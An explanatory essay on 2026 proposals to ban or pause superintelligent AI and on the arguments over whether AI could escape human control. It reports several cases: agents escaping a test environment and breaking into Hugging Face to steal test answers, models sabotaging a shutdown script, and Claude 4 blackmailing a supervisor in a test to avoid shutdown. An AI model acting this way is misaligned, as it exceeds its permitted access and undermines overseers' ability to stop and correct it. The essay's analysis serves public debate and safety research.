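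Some people inside the companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

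Both versions are still in committee, and Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much smaller AI rules. The Act would also require licensing of new models, which President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out. The politics may be changing, though. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants Democrats to put the pause and the ban at the top of their agenda "on day 1", and Lotz (2026) wrote on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift. Even then, Trump could veto the bill.

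### "Match or exceed", or "surpass"

Sanders and Casar have described the AI they want to ban in two ways. In their official summary, the ban covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. In the press release issued with it, the ban covers systems that "surpass" human intelligence. The bill they introduced three weeks later follows the press release on this point. It defines AI as superintelligent if it surpasses people's mental abilities in most fields, or if it could destroy humanity or strip it of power.

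The word "match" in the summary would have made the ban much wider. The leading laboratories say they aim to build a system that can do exactly what a person can, which would match people without surpassing them. The summary would ban such a system permanently, while the introduced text would let a company build it after the pause if the new department approved and the system had none of the precursor abilities.

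The word "match" might also have outlawed products already on sale. Amodei writes that AI is now surpassing people "in domain after domain", and a prosecutor could argue that today's best models match human performance across a broad range of tasks. If so, the permanent ban would already have covered most of the systems the temporary pause was meant for.

The change leaves a gap, since a machine only as capable as a good AI researcher could still be dangerous if a company ran a hundred thousand copies of it. The precursor clause closes part of this gap by banning AI that substantially accelerates AI research. But that clause could apply to existing models, because Amodei says AI's growing ability to build its successors has driven the faster progress since the summer. The dispute about "match" therefore becomes a dispute about how much acceleration is "substantial".

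Neither word specifies which humans a system should be compared with. A system might surpass the average adult in most fields but the best specialist in none. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence avoids this problem by referring to *all* humans and essentially all tasks. But that threshold is so high that a regulator might not learn a system had crossed it until after someone had built it. This is presumably why the Act doesn't rely on the definition alone.

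### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, written by ControlAI, to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, five days after Sanders's announcement. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel told Parliament that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

The American bill compares machines with people, while the test in ControlAI's draft is whether a system could seriously damage national security by overcoming the state's defences. This avoids arguments about intelligence but has some odd results. A narrow program that could only disable military communications might count as a superintelligence, while a system far better than any human mathematician would not if it posed no such threat.

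The draft would regulate three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources**, chiefly computing power. Suppliers that the Home Secretary designates would have to keep a register of who gets how much and for what.
- **Skills**, which are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Each counts only when the AI can do it independently, with people playing a nominal part.
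- **Accelerants**, which so far means automated AI research. The ban would apply when an AI materially influences the direction of the work and no person has approved each main stage in advance.

Anyone who intentionally works to develop a superintelligence, or recklessly disregards the risk of doing so, could go to prison for life. Training designed to materially improve one of the listed skills would count as helping to develop a superintelligence. Good intentions would not be a defence. A British security firm that trained an AI to break into its clients' networks, to find the holes before criminals did, might therefore face the same maximum sentence as a company trying to build a superintelligence. A court would consider the offender's role and precautions when setting the sentence.

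A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the destruction of the model, its training data and its code. Inspectors could test a system without letting its owner watch. Some of the drafting is still rough. For instance, section 20 sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), which creates no offence. The intended reference is evidently 13(9).

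Under the bill, the Home Secretary would also have to seek a worldwide ban, hold at least one ministerial meeting on it every six months, and prepare plans in case someone in Britain or abroad builds a superintelligence anyway. The bill could not restrict work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, so most of its effect on the danger would depend on the international talks.

Sobel's bill is very unlikely to become law because it is a private member's bill, and these rarely pass without government help. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers did not consider it the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures on national security.

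### A draft treaty

The proposed treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 is the most detailed plan for stopping everyone at once. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Inspectors would never have to apply that definition, because the treaty limits computing power and research at levels far below those at which anyone expects superintelligence.

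Under the draft, states would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need neither, and people could keep using existing models. To make the limits enforceable, the draft would require anyone with chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach many universities and small firms.

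The training limit in MIRI's draft treaty is a tenth of the one in Sanders's American bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The treaty would ban anyone from training either model again, but Sanders's pause would not cover them because both fall below its threshold.

The draft also restricts research, which it calls "normally a bad idea". It cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations five years from now would produce a model that today would take 243 times as many, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so a fixed limit on computing power would then permit models it now forbids. A single invention can bring a larger saving than a year of progress at that rate, and the draft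 credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a saving of about seven times. Without restrictions on research, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold until they were monitoring home computers, which the draft describes as both impractical and wrong.

They think the restriction is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. States would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and inspectors would allow only approved methods in permitted training runs. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. States that refused to comply would face sanctions, and other states could eventually act to disrupt their projects.

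Unlike the American ban, the treaty is meant to be temporary. The authors suggest lifting it once researchers have a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They admit that the political will does not exist, and propose starting with transparency measures and building up from there. The table compares the four texts.

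| Text | What it would prohibit | When it would end | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium (U.S. Senate) | Building or upgrading AI data centres | When Congress passes laws on eight points and expressly ends it | In committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity; some precursor abilities; for a time, training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The ban, never; the pause, once a new department is staffed and has set rules | In committee in both houses |
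| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (ControlAI) | AI able to overcome the British state's defences; automated AI research | No planned end | Presented; no government support |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations; research that leads towards superintelligence | When researchers can show it is safe, perhaps after decades | A proposal that no state has adopted |

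On 12 November 2026, non-profits including Public Citizen, an American consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported the case in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The lawsuit could succeed without a majority in Congress, but a judge would have to decide that building a dangerous technology is an unfair business practice, and an order would bind only the defendants.

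### What the companies propose instead

Employees made the first joint demand from inside the industry in July 2026. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier," came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The signatories warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately, so they asked only for Washington's help in building them. According to Nolan, the signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

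Amodei went further in September. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law stands in the way.
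3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints he suggested instead of an open-ended pause. When a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would have to show that the model had specific safety properties before going further.

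Washington responded with a voluntary deal, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September. The companies committed to internal controls on their leading models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. In Congress, the nearest thing to a moderate alternative is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight, transparency and independent evaluation that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* traces it to a 269-page draft from seven weeks earlier.

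In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined on 30 November what he wants in law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company that finished training a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. Staff could use the new model for safety work immediately, because the rule covers only capabilities research. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own and might lengthen it later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

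Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says this freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wants any federal law to mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to set stricter rules.

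The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It says laboratories should agree on limits to how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people, and raise those limits as safety methods improve and people themselves become more capable. A developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. Altman and Brockman add that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond human understanding. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of the future to it.

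OpenAI proposes using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as somebody guessing among eight equally likely options, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Formally, it is e raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece that came next. Marketing can do little to improve a model's score, but laboratories could compare scores only if they tested on the same text and divided it up in the same way. Perplexity is also poorly suited to a limit "relative to people", because there is no agreed human score.

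Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to those that didn't. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment. It says the pause came at a "real competitive cost", which is its main reason for wanting common rules.

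### Why some want a ban and others a speed limit

Sanders and Amodei both cite the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, and both fear that companies are losing control of their systems. Sanders concludes that nobody should build systems that people cannot fully control. Tom's Guide reports that when he introduced his bill, he compared the industry to a driver speeding towards a cliff, who should brake and not merely ease off the accelerator.

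Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the danger from AI depends on how carefully companies train, test and monitor their models, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies couldn't build AI safely.

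Much of the disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States might be able to take that long without losing its lead. Scher and colleagues want to be ready for it to take decades. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would fall back on a slowdown, resuming work as slowly as he could without losing.

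Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait in Anthropic's experiment to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei says he wants. The 60-to-90-day waits in the law Amodei proposes would total 360 to 540 days, which is roughly in line with that goal. These totals assume that each day of waiting delays the next model by a day, but in practice a company could spend much of the wait preparing the training run or using its older models.

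Amodei's argument about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a pause by the United States alone, but everyone who wants a long halt also wants China to stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If so, he differs from Lifland mainly on diplomacy. If not, his case rests on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that companies can make it safe, which thezvi says Amodei's essay does not explain.

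The effect of OpenAI's proposal depends on where the laboratories set the first limit. If they set it at human level, they would have agreed to something close to Sanders's ban on systems that surpass people, though they could raise the limit later. If they set it far above human level, it might never restrict anyone. Altman admits that choosing the limit is the hard part, and says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

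## Would advanced AI really escape human control?

All of these proposals, from a 90-day wait to a permanent ban, guard against an AI system that people can no longer correct or stop. Two arguments suggest this could happen. One is that a capable AI would seek power, and the other is that AI could improve itself too fast for people to react. These arguments depend on each other more than campaigners usually admit, because people could cope with a power-seeking AI that was too weak to do much harm, and could switch off a highly capable one that didn't resist.

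### Why an AI might seek power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a leading version of the power-seeking argument. His fellow philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as six claims about what will happen by 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards goals, at a price they can afford.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
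3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity loses its power altogether.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether misaligned agents would seek power. The usual argument that they would, which also underlies MIRI's comparison with Stockfish, is that resources help with almost any goal, while being switched off or retrained gets in the way. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

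Tarsney (2025) tested this idea mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He imagines an agent whose goals nobody knows, and asks which of two options it would probably choose. An option gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of results. If one option offers everything the other does and more, the agent can't do worse by taking it, and on some definitions of "wider" the agent is more likely than not to choose that option.

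But many choices offer different kinds of power, which nobody can rank without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to one in four, leaving each of the rest at one in twelve. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other nine will rule out the one it dreads. An agent that wants only one outcome will take the one-in-four chance, because ruling out a different outcome would give it only a one-in-nine chance.

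Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this difficulty because nothing else serves any goal better. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts most about an AI with a good chance of dominating everybody, and much less about an AI surrounded by strong rivals, for which a bid for power would be risky and take a lot of resources. So the power-seeking argument is strongest if one system can pull far ahead of everyone else, as an intelligence explosion might allow. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, or that aligning them will be difficult.

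### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that power is useful but disputes that AI agents would therefore seek enough of it to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To complete Carlsmith's argument, someone has to show that a wide range of agents would probably put power ahead of all such concerns.

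Defenders often point to training that went wrong. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a model trained on much of human writing is unlikely to fail so crudely. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

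That is a good answer to the old thought experiments in which a machine follows a programmer's one-line goal literally, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear a system that understands people well but has different goals. A chatbot's reply to a hypothetical question shows what it understands about morality, but is weaker evidence of what an agent will do when it has a task to finish.

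Other defenders rely on theorems. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that most ways of shuffling the rewards among the possible states of a simple model environment favour keeping options open. Since a machine that is off has no options, most shuffles also favour staying on. Thorstad replaces the "off" state with a large closed network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep. By the same theorem, most agents should choose Dreamland, and engineers could solve the shutdown problem by offering it to them. But if a clever agent would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being off, then we can't infer much from the number of available states about whether the agent would avoid being off either.

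Thorstad also objects to treating the shuffles as predictions. He could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady instead of helping her across the street, so most shuffles of his values would favour a crime, but that doesn't mean he is lucky not to be a criminal. This seems right as a criticism of the theorem, but the comparison is reassuring only if training shapes an AI's values about as dependably as upbringing shapes a person's, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

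Thorstad may also demand more than Carlsmith's argument requires, since its fourth claim is about "some" misaligned systems. If many companies deploy many agents, one that seeks power on a vast scale could be enough, provided it could beat both the people and the other AI systems in its way.

### Could people switch it off?

People who doubt that we could turn off a misbehaving AI rely again on instrumental convergence, since staying on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds two gaps in this argument. First, it considers goals one at a time, but an agent may have many, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the agent's interest in staying on. Second, it is too general to show that an agent would refuse to stop in the case that matters for extinction, when its actions are about to cause a catastrophe and people have asked it to stop.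 Such a catastrophe would ruin many goals, including many of the agent's own.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a more formal version of the argument. His agent can press its own shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to prevent anybody from pressing it. Given six assumptions about the agent's preferences, he proves that if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on, it will reliably prevent anybody from pressing the button. Thorstad replies that an agent's preferences may change once somebody asks it to do something. His dog, for example, likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. A request to shut down also gives the agent information, because it suggests that people expect harm if the agent carries on.

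This reply works if the agent cares about people's wishes or about the harm they are warning of. Thorstad says anyone who expects a superintelligent agent to care about neither should state and defend that assumption. He makes the same complaint about a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who treat every set of goals that fits an agent's training as equally likely, even goals that would make the agent behave strangely in new situations. He points out that a person who has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

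Experiments on real models have produced mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose study Thorstad examines in detail, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that their next request for a problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script and kept answering questions in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

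Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models if the instructions explained how to shut down, or if they said that a more capable system would replace the model and wipe it out. A system with a drive to survive should have resisted harder in the second case. More likely, the models were trying to finish their maths problems and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. That explanation is harder to apply to Anthropic's Claude 4. In one test, it was given fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

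As Thorstad says, none of this shows that a model would resist shutdown to carry on with a catastrophe. But careful wording may not always be enough, because somebody first has to think of the right words.

Engineers could try to remove the incentive instead. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid games to have no preference about how long a game lasted, and to collect as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. The training worked almost perfectly, but such an agent chooses a short game as readily as a long one, no matter how many more coins the long one offers. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax" and doubts that a danger nobody has established justifies it. If he is wrong about the danger, the loss is still a problem, because companies in a race will be tempted to skip the training.

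### AI that builds better AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Recursive self-improvement would then cause an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the mathematics that economists have used to study this. Let A stand for the efficiency with which AI systems use their chips, and suppose that A grows at the rate

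dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

where k is a constant. If r equals 1, A grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, growth speeds up so much that the curve heads for infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. With a fixed number of human researchers, r equals 1 − β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do the research, greater efficiency means that a company can run more of them on the same chips, and r rises to 1 + λ − β. Here λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who get in each other's way. So r exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β. If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, r would be 1.2 and growth would explode. If β were 0.9 instead, r would be 0.8 and growth would be slower than exponential.

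This model covers growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that accelerating growth would continue until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies spent vastly more on research. Growth also runs into bottlenecks. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the rest not at all, the whole process would become at most ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations also take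 time to build. People are bad at telling when rapid growth will end. Under one famous model published in 1960, the human population would become infinite by 2026.

Everyone in the debate can agree that ideas get harder to find, and the equation already allows for this through β. They disagree about whether β is larger than λ, which is an empirical question. The bottleneck argument is a strong objection to a singularity, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one, which is enough to alarm anyone worried about control.

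Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, and his examples include chess and Go ratings. Ord shows why ratings are unreliable evidence for this. The Elo scale used for chess is logarithmic, so steady gains in Elo amount to exponential gains in the odds of beating a given opponent. This doesn't refute Thorstad's other examples, such as weather forecasting. The choice of scale is just as much a problem for people who predict an intelligence explosion, since they have no agreed scale for intelligence either.

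Ord objects to the most extreme predictions. Growth can reach a singularity only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. In reality, designing and manufacturing new chips and training new models take time, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could cut that time to almost nothing. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate from the pace of human research to the pace of machine research, continue exponentially for a while and then level off.

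That would be fast enough to be dangerous. Ord points out that self-improvement would probably speed up AI's abilities more than it sped up safety research or society's ability to respond. A single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors. Larger jumps between models would deprive people of the chance to learn from moderately powerful ones, and that chance was the critics' main answer to the claim that humanity gets only one try. The leading company could also pull far ahead of its rivals, the situation in which Tarsney's argument is most predictive.

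In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reported that nobody had yet observed sustained self-improvement. The first part of the self-improvement loop is now running, as Amodei warned in September 2026. This is not yet the intelligence explosion Good described, and people may never be able to tell from growth figures alone whether one is coming. Ord notes that if some measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, the pattern would not by itself point to a singularity. He suggests that governments could require companies to report how long each round of improvement takes.

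### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as akin to a separate species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without taking control of it. Companies have to turn a new model into products, and customers then have to change how they work, which takes years. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that even recursive self-improvement would not be an exception.

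*AI as Normal Technology* disputes two steps in the case for a halt. It argues that intelligence alone does not give a system power over people, because people get most of their power from their tools and can use AI as one. It also argues that people can control AI without solving alignment, through ordinary methods such as auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers and giving a program only the access it needs. If these methods worked, a company could safely use an AI whose goals were slightly wrong, much as a bank can employ a dishonest clerk if it has good accountants.

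Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but it offers less protection against a hostile system. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that human criminals can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. An AI that had escaped from its developer would not have to wait either, so in the case of escape, their argument depends almost entirely on the ordinary controls.

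Critics doubt that past technologies are a good guide here. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual effects would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, let alone normal. The journalist Derek Thompson worries that AI models develop new abilities their developers didn't expect, which electricity did not do. Limiting a program's access sensibly is harder if nobody knows what it can do with that access.

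### What happened when models broke out

The two escapes that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 are awkward for Thorstad's argument. He wouldn't rob a bank to further his goals, but the models that stole the test answers broke into a system without permission because its contents would help them with a task, whatever they might have said about theft in conversation. This is a small-scale example of what instrumental convergence would lead one to expect. The models in the shutdown experiments also put the task ahead of the limit set for them.

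But stealing test answers is very different from seeking power over people, and the models' task alone is enough to explain the theft. Nor do the incidents show that AI could defeat humanity, or even a determined company. OpenAI found out what its models had done and was able to stop training when it decided to in September. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, although the containment that failed was also an ordinary control. MIRI's researchers would find the incidents less reassuring, because the danger they describe could come from a system with no desire for power, if it were much more capable than these models and just as persistent in finishing its task.

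Both disclosures came from the company concerned, so outsiders can't easily tell how many test runs passed without trouble, or how far the tests encouraged the behaviour. Such details can matter a lot. After Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in May that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they agreed that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can do some very long tasks almost alone. Today's agents are still unreliable, and a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others urge developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Unreliability would make it harder for an agent to take control, but it also means people can't rely on the agent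 to respect their limits.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the two arguments contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs. On average, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements in a pair were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about present facts and 11 per cent about values. Yann LeCun and the pessimistic computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how gradually AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and another way of sorting the disagreements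 might give different percentages, but the result fits the arguments above.

In principle, evidence could settle much of the dispute. Researchers can test whether the values a model shows in training carry over to new situations. They can also measure whether AI research speeds up faster than new ideas get harder to find, and whether monitoring and restricted access still work as models become more capable. But the most important tests would need a system strong enough to defeat people, and nobody would want to run them.

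Evidence alone can't settle who bears the burden of proof in the meantime, and Koçak and colleagues' scheme has no separate category for that question. Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that the existing arguments for power-seeking are incomplete. Nearly all his objections show that others haven't proved AI will escape control, rather than that it won't. Demanding such proof is sensible when deciding what to believe but less suitable when deciding what to permit, since people take precautions against many things they think unlikely. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

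Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments need a stronger justification for restrictions that come before any harm, fall on people not directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. They were writing mainly about criminals who misuse AI. A company that lost control of its own system would be directly responsible for the harm, and a ban passed by Congress would not bypass the lawmaking process. Only their point about acting before any harm would still apply to such a ban, but it is a serious one.

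A supporter of a ban can therefore accept every gap Thorstad has found and still ask a company to show that its next system will stay under control. Under the burden-of-proof argument, the supporter must first give a credible account of how things could go wrong. After the break-ins of 2026, the power-seeking argument seems credible enough to meet that requirement, but it does not come close to justifying MIRI's estimate that extinction is more than 90 per cent likely.

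## Would a pause lower the risk?

The possibility that AI could escape human control justifies a pause only if pausing makes that less likely. A pause could give researchers more time to learn how to align and monitor AI systems, and governments more time to hire inspectors and agree on rules. It could also give companies less reason to skip tests, since competitors couldn't overtake them during testing. Opponents think a pause could backfire by wasting the time, causing a sudden jump in AI's abilities once it ends, letting careless developers take the lead, or becoming a permanent ban that only a police state could enforce.

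### Could researchers use the time?

Some alignment researchers oppose a pause because it would limit them to testing their ideas on existing models, which might lack the faults that make stronger models dangerous. They point to the years before 2020, when nobody had a general-purpose model to experiment on. In their view, the theories of that period did little to help companies control the models they later built.

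Critics of the six-month pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 had a good objection, which was that researchers would have too little to study while it lasted. Amodei still says much the same about that year's models. The objection is weaker now because current models can plan, deceive people and break into computers, so researchers would have plenty to study if training stopped tomorrow. Nobody has measured how long it would take them to run out of things to learn from one generation of models.

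Governments could exempt safety work from a pause, much as the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere left laboratories open. But safety work would be hard to define. For example, companies trained chatbots on human feedback to make them follow instructions and behave decently, and this training also made them worth selling.

### The jump afterwards

Chips would keep improving during a pause on training. When it ended, developers could immediately train models with far more computing power than anyone had used before, and AI's abilities might jump suddenly rather than improve gradually. Researchers call this unused capacity a compute overhang. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy four times as much after a five-year pause. If researchers also kept improving algorithms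 threefold a year during the pause, the rate MIRI's draft treaty cites, the same money would go almost a thousand times as far.

A leap like this would do the most damage if AI would otherwise develop gradually, because people would lose the many tries at controlling it that gradual progress allows. It matters less to someone who already expects only one try.

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by the research group AI Impacts, found no clear case. The closest was land speed records, but the jump there did not last and few people were putting much effort into them. A reader replied on the AI Impacts site that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which will get cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models.

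Even a real overhang would not prove that a pause does harm. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful from the weaker claim that it makes a pause less helpful. Suppose that after a five-year pause, AI quickly reaches the level it would have reached without one. The world would still have had five more years to prepare, so the pause would have done harm only if the faster progress afterward reduced safety by more than those years improved it.

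### A pause in equations

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models how delay affects the risk. Gan follows one AI company from when its models can automate software engineering to when they outperform top experts at almost every mental task. The company divides its chips among serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance each month that people permanently lose control, given that they haven't already.

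Merely having a model in use is dangerous, and this "state hazard" builds up with every month. Moving to a stronger model that nobody understands yet is also dangerous, and Gan assumes that this "step hazard" depends on how far the company advances and not on how long it takes. Safety knowledge reduces both:

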